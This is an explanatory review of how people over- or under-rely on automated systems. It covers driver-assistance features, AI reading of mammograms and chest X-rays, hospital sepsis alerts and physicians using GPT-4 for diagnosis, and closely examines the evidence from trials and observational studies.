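Tesla owners complained to NHTSA about "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for no apparent reason. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a post by a seller of car accessories, puts the complaints at 314 at their peak in early 2022, 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry in 2026 after finding no crashes or injuries connected with the braking. Software updates may explain the decline, though some owners may have stopped complaining. The counts do not show how many drivers switched the system off.

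The evidence of disuse is better for simpler systems. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. They reported in 2018 that systems that warn of or prevent frontal collisions were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping systems were on in only about half. Owners evidently did not reject assistance in general. Lane systems may irritate people more because they react to ordinary driving, such as drifting towards a line or changing lanes without signalling, but the settings alone do not show why the systems were off.

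Switching a system off is under-reliance only if the driver would be safer with it on. That is plausible for emergency braking, which acts when the driver has failed to. The safety benefit of Autopilot's steering is much less clear, since an attentive driver may lose only convenience by switching it off. Ford's design allows a worse combination, in which a driver disables emergency braking for a trip but still uses BlueCruise. The NTSB wants Ford to prevent this. The San Antonio driver had left emergency braking on, but it did not detect the stopped car.

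### The manufacturers' case

Carmakers say they tell drivers plainly what to do. The manual for Huang's car had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before using the steering function for the first time, owners had to acknowledge a notice telling them to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel, and a reminder appeared each time they switched it on. Huang's wife recalled that he had been told about keeping his hands on the wheel. The warnings support Tesla's claim that he was responsible for supervising the car, but they did not get him to supervise it.

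Drivers can also blame a system that was not in control. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car had been on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

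Even an official report that a system was engaged does not establish that the system made a mistake or that the driver was relying on it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three such deaths in federal records in November, but the records are partly redacted.

Tesla's best-known argument is that its cars crash less often per mile on Autopilot. The comparison can mislead even if every number is correct, because the two sets of miles may be driven on different kinds of road. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, and Autopilot changes neither rate. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on motorways, Autopilot will still look twice as safe, with 1.2 crashes per million miles compared with 2.4 without it.

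Differences between drivers and between cars also affect a comparison with the whole country. If the average American, in an older car, crashes 1.5 times as often as a Tesla owner on the same roads, the national rate becomes 3.6, and Autopilot appears three times as safe.

The definition of a crash matters even more. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore inflate the apparent safety advantage more than fivefold, from three times as safe to about 17 times as safe in this example. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla, for instance because a car had no mobile signal or the impact had damaged its antenna.

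Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for road type and drivers' ages. Adjusting for road type removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, and adjusting for age removed the rest. The published rates are therefore not evidence that Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving. The adjusted rates do not show that it is more dangerous either, because Goodall had to rely on rough estimates of where Autopilot was used and who used it.

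A fairer test would compare the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off. If drivers could choose when to use it, they might switch it off in heavy rain or roadworks, so manual driving would include more of the difficult miles. Assigning the system at random to some trips would avoid that. The result would still measure the driver and the system together, so a low crash rate could come from careful supervision or from a system that seldom needed any.

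## Doctors reading medical images with AI

In medicine, researchers can show doctors the same scan with and without advice, and can decide when the advice will be wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from a normal image to one that almost certainly shows cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

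| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied score on all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A doctor who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still got most of the images wrong when the AI was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists scored only slightly above 70%.

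The radiologists had a suggestion for every rating, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 images they would have got wrong without one. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the suggestions misled them. When the suggested category was too high, the least experienced group's ratings shifted upwards much more than the most experienced group's. However, a rating that is one category off does not always change a patient's treatment. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

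Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. The difficulty of the images cannot explain this rise in omission errors, because the same people read the same images both times. Eye-tracking cameras also showed that the readers looked slightly less at these cases.

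False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had marked as suspicious, they cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The tool gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured them. They may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain part of both results. All ten readers used AI in that round, so there was no comparison group to rule this out.

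In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI's. An experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* supports this only slightly. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The wrong advice misled the radiologists in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they saw it after making their own assessment. Explanations lowered both rates, unlike in several of the experiments described earlier.

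### Right advice given too little weight

The largest experiment of this kind found that radiologists made too little use of AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability that each possible finding was present, sometimes with access to an AI system's estimate. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so a panel of five chest specialists supplied the right answers.

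The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

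To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence. If *p* is a radiologist's final probability that a finding is present, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,A + d\,R.$$

*R* is the log-odds the radiologist would have given the finding without AI. *A* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent, so it measures how strongly the prediction points towards the finding. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1, and would count in *A* only what the AI added to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26. They also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

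For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the chance should rise to 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist has already considered, the chance should stay at 20%, but the radiologist still raises it to 34%. The same habit therefore produces under-reliance in the first case and over-reliance in the second. Telling radiologists to trust AI more would reduce the under-reliance but worsen the over-reliance.

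These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because people who give advice too little weight on average can still follow it in the wrong cases. The form of the advice may also matter. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single definite category, and in its press release on that experiment, the Radiological Society of North America suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. But Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, and the uncertain ones reduced their accuracy.

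Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's four authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have made a similar case for giving AI and humans separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

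The effect of AI also varied widely between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists from the same research project. On a 100-point scale, AI increased the average error of the radiologist it harmed most by 1.3 points and reduced that of the radiologist it helped most by 1.4 points. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest images and having used AI before did not reliably predict who would benefit, and the AI's own errors affected the results much more than these factors did.

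Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more, but the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who happens to do badly on them will look weak, and will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI.

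In Dratsch's experiment, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions from the AI, but in Yu's it did not predict who benefited from the AI's help. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. An experienced doctor who discounts all advice will reject more of the wrong suggestions but also more of the right ones, and so may benefit no more overall than a less experienced doctor.

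### Time pressure in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that more experienced pathology staff relied less on AI. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

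AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of that line. But only 29 of these switches corrected an error, while 38 introduced one.

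The 38 harmful switches are 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. The chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice would be higher, because the expert was right at first and the AI wrong in fewer than half of the 560 cases. If there were 100 such cases, for example, the experts gave in 38% of the time. But some of the switches may have had nothing to do with AI. People who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the line by chance, and nobody made a second estimate without AI.

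Harmful switches were equally common with and without the time pressure of a countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. But the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases in each group, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the countdown made people rely on the AI more. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The increase was not necessarily a mistake, because people's own estimates get worse when they have only ten seconds, while the AI's do not. But they also have less time to notice when the AI is wrong.

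### What radiologists do in hospitals

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines real decisions rather than those made in an experiment, where participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. It covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that had introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the software found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it found one, they rejected the finding in 30% of cases in the first year but 12% by the second.

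The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The agreement rates cannot show which, because the diagnoses are the radiologists' own. The answer depends on how many of the alarms were true. In published tests, such software detects an average of 88% of clots and clears an average of 86% of healthy scans. If one scan in ten shows a clot, only 41% of the alarms from a system this accurate will be true, and rejecting just 12% of them would be serious over-reliance. If the system instead clears 99% of healthy scans, 91% of its alarms will be true, and a rejection rate of 12% is about right.

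Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists still rejected half of the software's positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, some of these radiologists must have been relying on the software too much or too little.

A screening trial in Stockholm with about 55,000 women gives clearer signs of under-reliance. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms, and radiologists then decided which women to call back for further tests. According to DOTmed, they called back 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers thought this behaviour might lead people to underestimate the benefits of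 AI. It is hard to establish how many cancers were missed as a result, because a woman who is not called back has no further tests at the time.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

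| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result by presenting the 12% reduction as an established effect. It also reports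 earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

The published rates imply that AI support led to about 76 more cancers found at screening (338 versus 262) but only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years (82 versus 93). Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, because sensitivity with AI would still have been 78% if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many there were of each.

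These results are consistent with the experiments in which AI led radiologists to miss cancers. The table below uses the detection rates that Taib's readers achieved on cancers the AI had missed. Its other figures are invented. In this example, the AI marks 800 of 1,000 cancers, and its marks raise a radiologist's detection rate on those 800 from 75% to 90%.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
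|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 800 | 600 | 720 |
| Missed by the AI | 200 | 142 | 78 |
| Total | 1,000 | 742 | 798 |

With AI, the radiologist finds 56 more cancers overall, even though they miss cancer in 64 women they would otherwise have diagnosed, because the AI doesn't flag it. Under these assumptions, AI does more good than harm as long as it misses fewer than 32% of cancers. It missed 35% in Taib's test set, which had a high proportion of AI errors.

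The Swedish trial used AI both to advise radiologists and to decide how many of them read each examination, so much of the benefit may have come from assigning two radiologists to the riskiest examinations. Omission errors would be most dangerous where the AI gave a low score, because a single radiologist then read the images knowing that the system had found little. To look for these errors, researchers could have several radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women in that group who later developed cancer, without seeing the score.

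The trial's result may not apply to other AI tools. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of AI for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used it. Pesapane notes that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later found no sign of the expected benefit.

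### Do doctors lose their unaided skill?

All these comparisons assume that a doctor's own ability stays the same. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether it declines after doctors use AI in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In trials, doctors have repeatedly detected more adenomas with this help, but few researchers had studied how well they perform when they later work without it.

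The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the months before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they used AI in some examinations, and in those without it they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

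But something other than AI may have changed at the same time. The centres began assigning examinations to AI or no AI at random only after the system had arrived, so the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised. Differences in patients' age and sex do not explain the drop, which became slightly larger after adjustment for them, but the patients may have differed in other ways, such as their reasons for having the examination. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres but by very different amounts. No centre carried on without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

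The doctors' workload may also have increased. There were 1,382 examinations in the second period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may examine each patient less thoroughly. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Either they lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else reduced detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a few months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill.

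They may also have changed their habits without losing any skill. Someone used to seeing growths highlighted may search less actively when the highlighting is off. A reminder or a short period of practice might reverse that, whereas a real loss of skill would need retraining. The study cannot distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill.

Newer studies do not settle whether using AI changes how well doctors read images without it. Rosbach's and Taib's participants did their unaided reading before they used AI, so the results cannot show whether using it affected that skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for years but measured how often they agreed with the software, not what they could find alone. A better test would introduce AI at different centres in random order and regularly check how well all the doctors read images without it.

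How much a loss of skill matters depends partly on how often doctors have to work without AI. If AI raised detection from 28% to 33% but lowered unaided detection to 22%, patients would still benefit overall as long as doctors used AI in more than 55% of examinations. However, doctors also need their own skill when they use AI, to find what it misses.

The risk may be greater for trainees. In an editorial on Taib's study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing young radiologists to work with AI. Those who train with it from the start may never develop the skill that experienced doctors could lose. A before-and-after study could not detect this, because there would be no record of how they performed before using AI.

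## Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Mortality rises by about 8% with each hour's delay according to the same article, and by 4% according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

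Many hospitals use software to watch for sepsis. A prediction model calculates a risk score from data in the patient's electronic record, such as age, diagnoses, blood tests, pulse and blood pressure. The original Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems, gives each item a fixed weight and updates the score every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, staff get an alert.

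A doctor who gets a sepsis alert is often busy with another patient and must first decide whether to look, whereas a radiologist already has the scan open when AI advice appears.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, it gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

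The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, staff would see roughly the following:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis (the alert's positive predictive value). Unflagged patients were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%).

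Doctors had also given timely antibiotics to about 17 of the 22 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The alerts could therefore have sped up treatment for only about five patients in 1,000. If checking each flagged patient took five minutes, staff would spend 15 hours finding those five, or about three hours per patient.

If only those five patients can benefit, the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms favours responding when a miss is at least 37 times as harmful as a needless response. A five-minute check could meet that standard, since untreated sepsis can kill. Giving antibiotics to all 181 patients would be much harder to justify. A doctor can therefore be right to check every alert and reject most of them.

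Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the original model in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

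### Two reasons for ignoring an alert

Staff who discount a warning system this poor are not necessarily under-relying on it. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that sepsis pop-ups were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. If they are right, it is sensible for them to give these alerts little weight.

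But frequent false alarms can also lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit, including true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this danger and notes that clinicians override more than 90% of alerts in some medication systems. The problem is usually called alert fatigue, though people do not always feel tired of alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described failing to notice some alerts and dismissing others after a superficial look. Many considered these shortcuts efficient, so asking people whether they have alert fatigue is a poor way to detect it.

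A high override rate doesn't show whether staff are discounting alerts sensibly or dismissing them out of habit. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are true, and each dismisses 880, an override rate of 88%. Staff on the first ward check the patients and dismiss 860 false alerts and 20 true ones. Staff on the second dismiss alerts regardless of the patient, so they dismiss about 774 false alerts and 106 true ones, missing more than five times as many true alerts as the first ward.

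To tell the wards apart, a hospital needs to know which flagged patients had sepsis and how often staff dismissed true and false alerts. It also needs to know what the records showed at the time, because a doctor may reasonably dismiss a true alert about a patient who has no other sign of sepsis. It helps to know whether staff opened the record before dismissing the alert, and whether they dismiss more alerts about similar patients when they are busy or have just had many false alarms. If dismissals fall after a hospital installs a more accurate system, staff were probably responding to the quality of the old one. Dismissals alone don't show why staff reject the alerts, and the same is true of drivers who switch off lane-keeping systems.

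### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University collected some of this evidence on their own machine-learning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed its use at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases, and about 25% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Clinicians could open an alert, see the reasons for it and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

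Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of the TREWS alerts. In earlier studies of various clinical alerts, response rates ranged from 6% to 45%. TREWS alerts were more accurate than those of many earlier systems, but the hospitals had also built them into clinicians' ordinary work. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one hospital had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

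Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they judged. The rate was 71% for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, which implies about 25% for the rest. Clinicians were therefore not simply dismissing or accepting alerts out of habit, but they still dismissed the alerts for about 2,200 patients with sepsis.

Some of these dismissals look reasonable given the evidence at the bedside, because clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. However, an early warning is most useful before those symptoms appear. Other findings suggest overload or habit. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night, even after adjustment for the patients' symptoms, and less likely to judge an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours.

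In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported that mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, a relative reduction of about 19%, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the researchers did not randomly assign patients to have theirs confirmed promptly. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) nevertheless calls the study a trial and credits much of the system's success to clinicians' involvement in its design.

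Henry and colleagues found that clinicians more often dismissed true alerts about patients who were severely ill in other ways. Such patients may be more likely to die even if they get antibiotics promptly. Suppose that 10% of patients with straightforward sepsis die and 25% of those with complicated illness do, whether or not anyone confirms the alert. If straightforward cases make up 80% of the patients whose alerts are promptly confirmed but only 58% of the rest, mortality will be 13.0% in the first group and 16.3% in the second, a gap of 3.3 percentage points even though the alert has no benefit.

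Adjustment removes only the part of such a gap that comes from recorded differences. It doesn't account for what a doctor notices at the bedside but nobody writes down, or for less busy doctors both answering alerts sooner and giving better care. The same problem affects Henry and colleagues' finding that antibiotics were ordered 1.85 hours sooner for patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and might have ordered them just as soon without the alert.

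### What randomised trials have found

A fairer test assigns the alerts at random and compares all the patients, whatever their doctors did. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven such trials of various alert systems, covering 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients got them only five minutes sooner on average with alerts. Both differences could be due to chance.

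The largest trial, SCREEN, came too late to be included in that review. It covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, in breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It did not use machine learning. The wards began with alerts that staff could not see and switched to visible ones in random order.

According to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for the period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because more of the patients with visible alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the apparent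 benefit depends entirely on whether the statistical model accounted for these changes correctly. Even after adjustment, new kidney dialysis, a bowel infection linked to antibiotics, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were all more common with alerts.

SCREEN also shows that a response rate can be a poor measure of reliance, because staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged more than 70% of visible alerts, but only 14.2% of patients with visible alerts were tested for lactate, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues, within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% when the alert was silent. Some patients may not have needed the test.

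Trials of machine-learning alerts have had mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. In an earlier trial in one emergency department, staff received alerts from the original Epic model for 285 patients, while alerts for another 313 were silenced. The patients with alerts got antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Even an inaccurate model can evidently speed up treatment in some settings.

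*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) found no such benefit in four children's emergency departments. With the system, 39.0% of children got antibiotics and fluids within an hour of staff suspecting sepsis, compared with 38.9% without it. Alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the system seldom raised an alert and staff found it valuable and unobtrusive. Since the hour began only when staff suspected sepsis, the measure may have missed part of any benefit from alerts that made them suspect it sooner. However, children were no less likely to go into shock with the system.

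### Revised models and newer deployments

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. The original used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. An alert based on a doctor's own suspicion can look accurate in a test but be useless to that doctor. Mirugwe cites a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in which the original model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when tested only on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

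Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version.

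Staff on a ward may hardly notice the improvement. At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases counted, compared with 33% in the 2021 study, but its positive predictive value was 13%, almost the same as the earlier 12%. About seven in eight flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable score. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have warned of only about 42% of all cases there.

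The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports much better outcomes after one health system made the Epic model's output visible to clinicians in August 2024. In the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without the model. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. But a fall of a third in all deaths is too large to credit to sepsis alerts without stronger evidence. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients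 with sepsis accounted for 46% of deaths in hospital. If the share was similar here and the alerts helped only patients with sepsis, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly three quarters of those patients' deaths. The four months also excluded most of the winter, and the study had no randomised comparison group.

An evaluation of alerts in north-west London hospitals also found a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients, but it too was observational (ARC Northwest London, *Digital Sepsis Alert*).

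Better alerts seem to change how clinicians respond. Two emergency departments added a language model to their sepsis system, COMPOSER, to read clinical notes when the original prediction was uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that the share of alerts for which clinicians said they suspected no infection fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, though the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. Alerts also became about twice as frequent, at roughly 250 a month, so a drop in their number does not explain the greater acceptance. The result fits the view that clinicians had good reason to reject the old alerts, but they may instead have become more inclined to agree with the system. Checking the rejected alerts against the patients' later diagnoses would help settle the question.

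Another approach is to have the alert call a rapid response team automatically, so that a busy doctor can't dismiss it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an Epic model that detects patients getting worse for any reason, not just sepsis. When the model's alerts called the hospital's team automatically, the team was activated more often and fewer inpatients died, though the link may not be causal. The drawback is that false alerts also call the team.

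## Physicians using chatbots for diagnosis

Software that reads mammograms or monitors patients for sepsis performs one fixed task. A physician can ask a chatbot about any patient, but has to decide what to ask, how much information to include and what to do with the answer.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

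Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92%.

### Under-reliance, poor prompting or a generous test?

The gap between 76% and 92% looks like under-reliance, as if the physicians had rejected advice that was better than their own judgement. The trial cannot confirm this because the physicians did not record an answer before they used GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the explanations proposed for its result, which include poor prompts and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradict a first impression.

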